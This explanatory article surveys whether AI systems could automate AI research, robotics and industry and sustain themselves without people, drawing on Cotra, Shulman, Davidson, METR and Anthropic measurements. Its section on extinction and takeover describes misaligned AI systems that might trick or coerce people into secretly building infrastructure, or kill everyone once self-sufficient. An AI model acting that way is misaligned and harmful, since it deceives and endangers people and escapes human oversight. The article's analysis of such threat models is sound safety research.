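# Automating AI research, robotics and industry: could AI systems sustain their own industrial base?

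## What it would mean for AI to sustain its own industry

Self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems and machines that could keep itself running and growing without people. It would need its own power stations, mines, chip plants and repair crews, with robots doing the physical work that people do now. No such population exists, but some forecasters think one could appear within about a decade. AI systems would first take over AI research, the systems they develop would make robots capable, and the robots would come to run the industry that produces both AI and robots. Others expect this to take half a century or doubt that it will ever happen.

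In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sets a clear test for this milestone. She asks whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. To keep running, they would need robots to repair and eventually replace the power infrastructure and the buildings that house their chips. Making more copies would be harder. The systems could at first run more copies on their existing chips by making their code more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. Robots would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuits using light), and construct new buildings and power sources. Over longer periods, the systems would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection from geomagnetic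 storms and the heat and pollution of their own industry. Cotra thinks all this would take science well beyond what humans know.

Self-sufficient AI, on her definition, is a set of AI systems plus enough physical infrastructure to pass that test: the chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that can build and maintain that industry. "Indefinitely" means until growth meets hard physical limits. The definition doesn't specify a growth rate, so a population that grew by 1% a year would qualify, and so would one that doubled every month. Whether such an industry is possible, how fast it could grow and when it might arrive are separate questions.

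The definition also depends on deployment. An AI system that could run a power station does not meet it if people still run the power stations. If those people died, the system might not be able to build robots before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that it might improvise something. She considers the dependence on deployment an advantage of the definition, because she expects deployment to follow quickly once the capabilities exist. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and they could take over slower suppliers. She therefore doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, Lee estimates that it would take ten to twenty years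 to get from a first robot with all the relevant human abilities to a cheap, repairable fleet of 100 million or more.

### From AI research to industrial growth

The chain starts with AI research, the work of improving AI systems. A company trains a model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve, which takes months. The company then puts the finished model to work. Software can be copied freely, so the number of copies working at once depends on computing power, or compute, which is the number of calculations the available chips can do each second. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an explainer from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI had enough compute in 2025 to run about seven million AI workers with the abilities of GPT-5, its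 leading model that year. If workers like these could do AI research, they would improve the software, which would provide more or better AI researchers on the same chips.

If AI systems did the research that improves computing, they would create a feedback loop, and whether it sped up or died out would depend on how steeply the returns to research diminish. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained the arithmetic in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He starts with chips, because economists have measured the trend there. Over several decades, computing performance rose about a million-fold, or 20 doublings, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each gain took more work than the last. But if every doubling of performance had also doubled the number of AI researchers,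 the supply of researchers would have grown far faster than the need for them.

For AI software, Shulman guesses that each doubling takes 25 to 35 percent more work than the one before. If the figure is 30 percent and AI systems do all the research, the next doubling needs 1.3 times the work but has twice the workforce, so it takes 65 percent as long. Starting from eight months, the intervals run 8, 5.2, 3.4 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 23 months. Nothing can double infinitely often in two years, so something else has to intervene. Shulman suggests it could be the limits of what software can do on given hardware, or any input that the AI systems cannot multiply. If each doubling instead needed 2.5 times the work of the last, the intervals would lengthen from 8 months to 10 and then 12.5.

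AI research supplies robotics with the software that controls robots. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that systems produced by automated research would probably learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making semiconductors, from a small fraction of the data that today's systems need. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since remote work already includes real-time control and spatial reasoning. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which suggests that a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work. Binder's argument does not assume any self-improvement, so on his account automated research could bring the later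 steps forward but is not strictly necessary for them.

A good controller makes robots worth building in quantity. Shulman told Patel that manufacturers make robot hands only in very small runs, partly because nobody has the software to use them. Until robots are plentiful, he pictures people doing the physical work, using a smartphone and a headset to follow an AI system's instructions. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought treat this AI-directed human labour as the first stage of the physical expansion. They expect that expansion to begin later than the one in AI research, because physical tasks are more varied, provide less data to learn from and involve more real-world friction. They also expect it to be slower, because robot technology improves more slowly than AI chips and algorithms, and building robots and factories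 takes longer than copying or training an AI system.

To sustain its own industry, a large robot workforce must be able to supply everything it depends on, including its own replacements. Davidson and Hadshar describe an array of machines in many factories that reproduces itself as a whole, with each machine making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. No single robot has to copy itself. Gaps matter more at this step than at any other, because an industry that makes 99 percent of its parts and gets the rest from human suppliers fails Cotra's test, although it might still grow very fast.

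A complete supply chain allows growth to compound. Today a country that doubles its factories cannot also double its workers, so its output rises by much less than double. If machines can make the workers too, doubling everything roughly doubles output, which can then be used to expand production again. In *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson built a model in which growth rises from 4.3 percent a year, a doubling every 16 years, to 45 percent, a doubling every 18 months. Ten doublings multiply output by about a thousand. Some of the new output is chips and electricity, which provide more compute for AI research, the start of the chain.

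### Six milestones

Cotra has also proposed a way to mark how far a sector has moved towards doing without people: remove all the humans and see how far output falls. In farming the fall is 100 percent and always has been. Tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow, and giving them up might well cut yields by more than 90 percent, but with nobody to drive them they would stand idle and everyone would starve. (The two losses need not add up to 100 percent, since people and machines make each other more productive.)

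She calls the first threshold adequacy, where machines alone can produce some output, however little. At parity, removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the humans, even if people were still better at many particular tasks. At supremacy, removing the humans would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a program playing alone wins more games per dollar than one with a human partner, who does best by deferring to the program on every move.

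Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI production is her name for the physical stack that makes and runs AI systems, including chips, chip plants and their equipment, and power plants.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without humans, AI systems still make some progress in improving AI | Without humans, machines still turn out some of the chips, power and equipment that AI needs |
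| Parity | Removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the humans | Removing the AI systems and their robots would cut output more than removing the humans |
| Supremacy | Removing the humans would speed progress up | Removing the humans would raise output |

Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficiency, but not quite the same. Machines that made some chips, but fewer than wore out, would be adequate, yet their numbers would eventually fall to zero. Supremacy in AI production goes well beyond self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks a system at that level would have mastered so many physical skills that people could contribute nothing to any physical goal whose success an outsider could check.

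These thresholds are easier to define than to observe. No company would hand its research over to AI agents as soon as they might barely cope, so they could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. In 2026, Cotra guessed that the agents of the time would get stuck within weeks without people, but she was not sure. The result also depends on how long one waits after removing the people, since an unstaffed power grid might run for a while and then fail. The definition of self-sufficient AI avoids this problem by including the word "indefinitely".

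### Where the idea came from

The research loop, in which AI helps to improve AI, is the oldest part of the idea. Alan Turing remarked in 1950 that a machine might help to write its own programs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities would design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His argument concerns design and doesn't address who would build the machines. Hanson's model draws on labour economics. In it, computers first do a few jobs and make human workers more valuable, then become cheap enough to replace them, and growth jumps because machine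 workers can multiply as fast as the demand for them. Hanson also mentioned an extrapolation from past growth, with wide uncertainty, that gave a median date of around 2025 for a shift to the economy doubling every one or two years, which has not occurred.

Engineers had meanwhile sketched self-reproducing factories, and Shulman's interview combined these ideas. He expected software to progress faster than hardware, since a software improvement reaches every existing chip at once while a new chip design helps only the chips made after it. He then asked how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce another set of equal size. Davidson and Hadshar, in what they call a rough research note, named the physical half of the process the industrial explosion. They divided it into AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories and, eventually,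 nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at atomic scale. Most of this work concerned how fast industry could grow, but Cotra's milestone shifted attention to whether AI could sustain it without people.

### Extinction, takeover and political power

Cotra studies whether AI systems could take over the world. In the most extreme scenario, misaligned systems (ones whose goals conflict with what people want) kill everyone. If those systems still needed people to repair the power lines, they would destroy themselves too. Systems that aim to survive would therefore need to be self-sufficient first. A system that miscalculated, or didn't aim to survive, might kill everyone anyway.

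She warns against treating the milestone as a safety margin. AI systems could trick or coerce people into building the infrastructure for them, possibly in secret, and they might hold power securely while still relying on humans for important physical work. She would therefore rather track how many people the AI systems still need, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If that number fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced or willing helpers would be enough. Lee doubts that it could fall so far before robots can do nearly everything, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. For example, if a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

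Binder worries that automation could weaken political accountability well before it makes the last worker unnecessary. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he argues that this need has supported accountability. Rulers whose machines did the producing and the fighting could ignore their people, as some rulers with oil wealth already do. The comparison gives the argument some support, but Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil, so earlier institutions evidently matter too. Between states, Binder expects a small population with an autonomous industrial base to have more military power than a much larger one without it. If output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build human-level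 AI and still win the industrial race. Workers might not lose their leverage at once. Binder thinks factories could employ more people while the first robots are scarce, and for those years workers might have more bargaining power than they do now.

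## How much AI research AI systems already do

By mid-2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and carried out many of its experiments, while people still decided what to work on. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research and development (R&D) into four stages: generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and gathering data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked researchers which parts would be automated. They expected engineering to be automated before idea generation, with coding first, and so far they have been right.

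### From writing code to choosing questions

SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, and counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's own tests. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that the best score rose from about 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent in 2026, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Human maintainers rejected half of the fixes that passed the tests, for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary. Chan and colleagues add that material from public code repositories can leak into training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

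Marina Favaro and Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that many of the company's staff thought code written by its Claude models was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though some disagreed.

AI systems also increasingly run experiments and find out why they fail. In a test called CORE-Bench, an agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) receives the code and data behind a published paper. It has to install the software the code needs, run the code and answer questions about the results. Clark reports that the best score rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025, when one of the test's creators declared it solved. Rerunning finished code is much easier than getting a new idea to work. Favaro and Clark describe a harder case, in which a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing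 tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the debugging option that caused the crashes in about two hours. Favaro and Clark estimate that a person would have needed two or three days. Anthropic chose to publish this success, so it may not be typical. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI systems can help with the largest training runs, where researchers watch for trouble and intervene as they go.

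AI systems do best when someone has fixed the goal in advance and a computer can check the answer. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so the result does not mean that real training runs would become 52 times faster.

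Agents are worse at improving a model's abilities than at speeding up its code. In PostTrainBench, each agent takes a small, freely available model and trains it further to raise its score on a particular benchmark. Clark gives a top score of 25 to 28 percent in April 2026, compared with 51 percent for versions tuned by professional researchers at leading laboratories, which is a demanding baseline.

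Anthropic has also let agents design experiments. In a project it published in April 2026, the agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic measured results by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

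The agents had about ten times as many working hours as the two people (assuming an ordinary week), but at that price the difference hardly matters. It matters more that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Agents with a score to aim for can try many things and keep whatever works, but much research has no agreed score. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

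There is less evidence on how well AI systems choose what to do next. Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. This test favoured the models because it included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. When the staff repeated it on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The improvement between models is therefore more informative than the 64 percent figure itself.

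Clark does not think AI systems can yet invent radically new ideas, but he argues that research can advance without many of them, because most progress comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Ideas like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Favaro and Clark think people are still better at deciding which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

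### Time horizons

METR measures many of these skills on a single scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success.

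The curve gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For many models it falls slowly. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, reported that METR first estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 percent success but only 27 minutes for 80 percent. A company that needs work to be right four times out of five would have to assign the model tasks much shorter than its 50 percent horizon.

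A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length and doesn't apply to each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

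The human times also come from people new to the project. Someone who already knows the codebase might need far less time, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, but METR has found that agents do worse on messier work, and much worse when people judge the whole result. Epoch AI similarly criticizes the underlying tests for leaving out many of the tasks and complications of research.

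Even so, the growth has been striking. These are approximate 50 percent horizons as Clark and METR have reported them:

| Year | Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

Favaro and Clark put the recent doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven on the earlier trend. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. In March it corrected a fitting error that had raised recent values by up to 20 percent, so the true doubling time is probably a little longer.

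METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the 50 percent point, it needs tasks that a model fails about as often as it completes. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, that point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and its estimate depends on a few results. The estimate is even less reliable because the curve is shallow. With the slope implied by the first Opus 4.5 figures, raising success from 50 to 60 percent on tasks of a given length would double the estimated horizon. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is within the range METR trusts, but we can't infer much from "at least 16 hours" about how much better Mythos Preview is. METR and Epoch AI have since built MirrorCode, a coding test with longer tasks, announced in June in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

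### What the laboratories count

The main evidence of how much work companies give to AI systems comes from the companies themselves, since test scores don't measure this. The best-known figure is from Anthropic, where Claude had written more than 80 percent of the lines merged into the production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90 percent or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure is probably an underestimate of Claude's share, because Anthropic can't trace every line and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically.

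The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which tries to cover research as a whole. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale, which Epoch AI developed, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3 Claude "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

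Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90 percent. It had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems assess AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If a newer model gives higher ratings, the figures could rise with no change in the work. A jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months would be hard to produce through higher ratings alone, but the exact figure deserves little weight until outsiders can check it.

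Clark notes that OpenAI wanted to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. Early that month, it published an update on its efforts to automate research, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Outsiders would find this goal harder to check than the share of code written by AI, because interns differ widely in how much they can do without help.

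Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 people in Anthropic's research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Favaro and Clark thought the true gain was somewhat lower. There is good reason to doubt such estimates, because METR's research found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and better models do not fix that. In a METR trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19 percent, according to the summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, but models have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

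Anthropic has relied on such opinions for a safety judgement. Its risk report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily take over its entry-level researchers' jobs. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to settle the question, so the claim depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. In another review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked how much research could speed up before it was fully automated.

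### Why 80 percent of the code is not 80 percent of the progress

Suppose a research team spends 40 percent of its time writing code, and an AI system then does all of it instantly. AI now writes 100 percent of the code, but the team's other work takes as long as before, so each project takes 60 percent of the old time and the team finishes 1.67 times as many. In general, if AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup as 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). However large *s* becomes, the speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *f*).

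At Anthropic, engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and staff came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. The amount of code written can also be a poor measure of useful output. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about a billion code submissions in 2025 and was on course for about 14 billion in 2026, but the amount of useful software produced is unlikely to have grown 14-fold.

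The share of tasks that AI leads is a better measure of automation, but it can be misleading too. Cheap AI labour encourages people to take on jobs that were not worth doing before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but without Claude many of the errors would almost certainly have gone unfixed. Such work raises AI's share of tasks by more than it speeds up model improvement. A simple count also gives a routine data-cleaning job the same weight as the decision about what to train next.

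To measure progress itself, Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less computing it takes each year to reach a fixed score. If the same score takes half as much computing as it did a year ago, efficiency has doubled. This would show the rate of improvement but not how much of it came from AI, so they suggest 14 metrics and advise reading them together.

Several of their other metrics would be harder to inflate than lines of code. Software could record how researchers divide their time, which would show what work they have handed over. A company could report how much of its research budget goes on computing instead of staff, though that share would also rise if it ran bigger experiments. It could list what its agents may do without a person's approval. Most directly, it could give the same tasks to people alone, AI systems alone and mixed teams, then compare the results. Such trials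 are expensive, and their results depend on the tasks and the people's skill, but they would show whether people still add anything.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimated that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range of that estimate as 1.3 to 3 times. Staff using the best internal model reported much larger individual gains, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. METR had unusual access to internal data, but Anthropic removed most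 of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate or the reasoning behind it.

### Could the agents carry on alone?

Cotra doubted that AI systems had reached adequacy in AI research, the point at which they could make some progress without people. But she allowed in Planned Obsolescence that tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field a little over several years.

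The evidence since then supports her caution in both directions. Agents can already speed up training code, run long series of experiments and test their own hypotheses against a score. Left with a working data centre and a list of benchmarks, they would probably find some improvements. But to keep making progress for years, they would have to notice when a score had stopped measuring anything useful, choose a new direction and manage large training runs, and there is least evidence that they can do these things. METR found that AI contributed to Anthropic's research mainly as an assistant, though there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as concluding that AI could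 not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The absence of any work at AL5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent may have a supervisor without needing one. Companies keep people involved for safety and because supervised agents get more done. The experiment with the weak and strong models comes closer to testing adequacy, but people gave its agents a problem and a scoring system. A clearer test would give agents a fixed supply of computing, let them choose their own problems for months, and then check whether they could still produce better models at the end.

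On present evidence, AI systems have probably not reached adequacy if progress has to continue for years, but they may have if a few months of small efficiency gains are enough. Parity is further away. If AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, removing it would cut the company's current pace by about half, or somewhat more at first, since some of its engineers no longer write code themselves. Parity would require that removing the people slow the company by less than that, so the agents alone would need to keep up at least half the current pace. Even if AI had tripled the rate, the top of METR's range, they would still need to keep up a third.

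## Whether automated research would speed itself up

Even if AI systems did all AI research, the intelligence explosion that Good predicted might not follow. Research would speed itself up only if better software enlarged the AI workforce faster than new improvements got harder to find.

Many people call this process "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree about what the phrase means. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some writers use it for any feedback from AI systems to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for research that needs no people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks instead whether AI could sustain its own acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up without growth in human researchers, training compute or any other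 outside input.

### The condition on returns

Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Software efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a single number, *r*, to describe how hard it is to find software efficiency gains. *r* is the number of times software efficiency (*S*) doubles when the total research ever done on it (*I*) doubles once, so *S* grows in proportion to *I*^*r*. To double *S*, researchers must multiply *I* by 2^(1/*r*), and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.

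If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, a doubling of *S* also doubles the workforce. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the time for each doubling as a multiple of the time for the previous one:

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes equally long. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. If the first doubling takes three months, the formula gives these times:

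| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.0 months | 5.4 months | 13 years |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 2.7 months | 2.4 months | 19 months |
| 3 | 1.9 months | 1.2 months | 8 months |

Ten doublings are a thousand-fold improvement. At *r* = 1.2, an infinite series of doublings would take about 27 months in total, so some limit the formula leaves out would have to take effect before then. Shulman's guess about AI software implies an *r* of about 2.3 to 3.1.

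The first doubling might be quick, because automation would give research a large one-off boost. Eth and Davidson estimated in early 2025 that AI efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. The boost could be smaller at first. If the earliest automated researchers needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

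With a fast enough start, progress could be dramatic for a while even if *r* were below 1. If the first doubling took one month and *r* were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in ten months, and progress would then slow markedly. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that AI was already improving about 64-fold a year from software, hardware and spending combined. The two rates are in the same range, but the 30-fold gain would start from systems that could already do all AI research.

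### How large are the returns?

In principle, *r* is easy to estimate from history by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research. For instance, algorithms of all kinds have typically become about 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while programming employment and the number of computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. These figures give an *r* of 4, though Eth and Davidson warn that the assumptions behind this estimate are questionable.

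The most relevant data they found came from image recognition. Epoch AI measured how quickly the computing needed to train image-recognition systems fell between 2012 and 2022. It measured research effort by counting the people publishing on computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of this software is quite unlike the large language models that would do the research.

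Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upwards. Training efficiency leaves out later improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model or giving it better tools, and they think counting these could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. It also misses much of the value of new abilities, and including that could plausibly double *r* again. Their best guess is that *r* lies between about 1 and 4.

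These adjustments matter a great deal, because without them the image-recognition range includes values both above and below 1. The reasons for adjusting are sensible, but the size of the adjustments is a guess. The number of authors is also a poor measure of research effort if their average ability changed over the decade. More seriously, researchers had much more computing power in 2022 than in 2012, so counting only people credits them with progress that the extra computing may have made possible.

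Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by counting computing power as a research input too. They weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. The number of staff at leading companies and the stock of AI chips have both roughly tripled each year, so the total input does too, whatever the weights. If efficiency also triples each year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024 for the main stage of training, *r* is exactly 1, which is on the boundary. A later estimate uses another reasonable measure of efficiency, covering every stage of development, and puts the gain at tenfold a year, which would make *r* about 2.1.

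Even a high *r* could not last forever. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, and *r* would have to fall to zero at the limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think that limit is just above human ability. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, assuming 10^15 a second. The largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10^26. If the brain estimate is right, training could become about 100 times more efficient before it matched the efficiency of human learning, and the gap would be larger for systems trained with more computing. That is nearly seven doublings of efficiency, but we can't tell from this comparison how hard they would be to achieve.

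### The need for computing power

The main objection to a rapid software loop is that researchers need computing power to run experiments. Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If automation multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand but the supply of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power.

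Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A standard formula for research output, with equal weights on researchers *L* and computing power *K*, is

(½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *L* times *K*. If automation multiplies the researchers by 1,000 and computing power stays fixed, output rises as follows:

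| Elasticity σ | Rise in output with 1,000 times the researchers | Highest possible rise with any number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | no limit |
| 2 | 266-fold | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double output. At 0.8 there is still a ceiling, but an eightfold rise would transform the field. The objection therefore depends on how severe the computing bottleneck is, not just on whether there is one.

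Eth and Davidson's first reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an experiment always means training a model of the same size, doubling training efficiency allows twice as many experiments on the same chips. If running a model becomes more efficient at the same rate as training it, the number of AI researchers doubles too. Both inputs to the formula have then doubled, so research output doubles whatever the value of σ. On these assumptions, the fixed stock of chips does not stop the loop.

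But experiments may have to grow along with the best models. An idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one, or matter only for abilities that small models lack. If useful experiments always require a fixed fraction of the compute used in the largest training run, and companies use their efficiency gains to build more capable models, the number of useful experiments stays the same even as the number of researchers grows. In that case, the table applies in full.

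Past data have not settled which assumption is closer to the truth. In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers and experiments can replace each other, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One reason is that it is unclear whether experiments need more computing as training runs get bigger. An estimate that treats a given amount of computing as equally useful every year will attribute more progress to computing than one that adjusts for the growing size of models. Companies have also increased their staff and computing together, so there are few examples of one growing a thousandfold without the other.

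AI companies could run a better test by randomly assigning extra researchers to some teams and extra computing to others, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but acknowledge that it would be expensive. Companies could save money by using AI agents in place of the extra researchers. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

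To get more from a limited number of experiments, researchers can often use much smaller models to predict how a large model will perform. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Tireless AI researchers could also check each experiment for bugs before running it, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and study every result in more depth. This would help, but if bugs and poor design waste half of a company's experimental computing, eliminating all the waste would only double the number of useful experiments.

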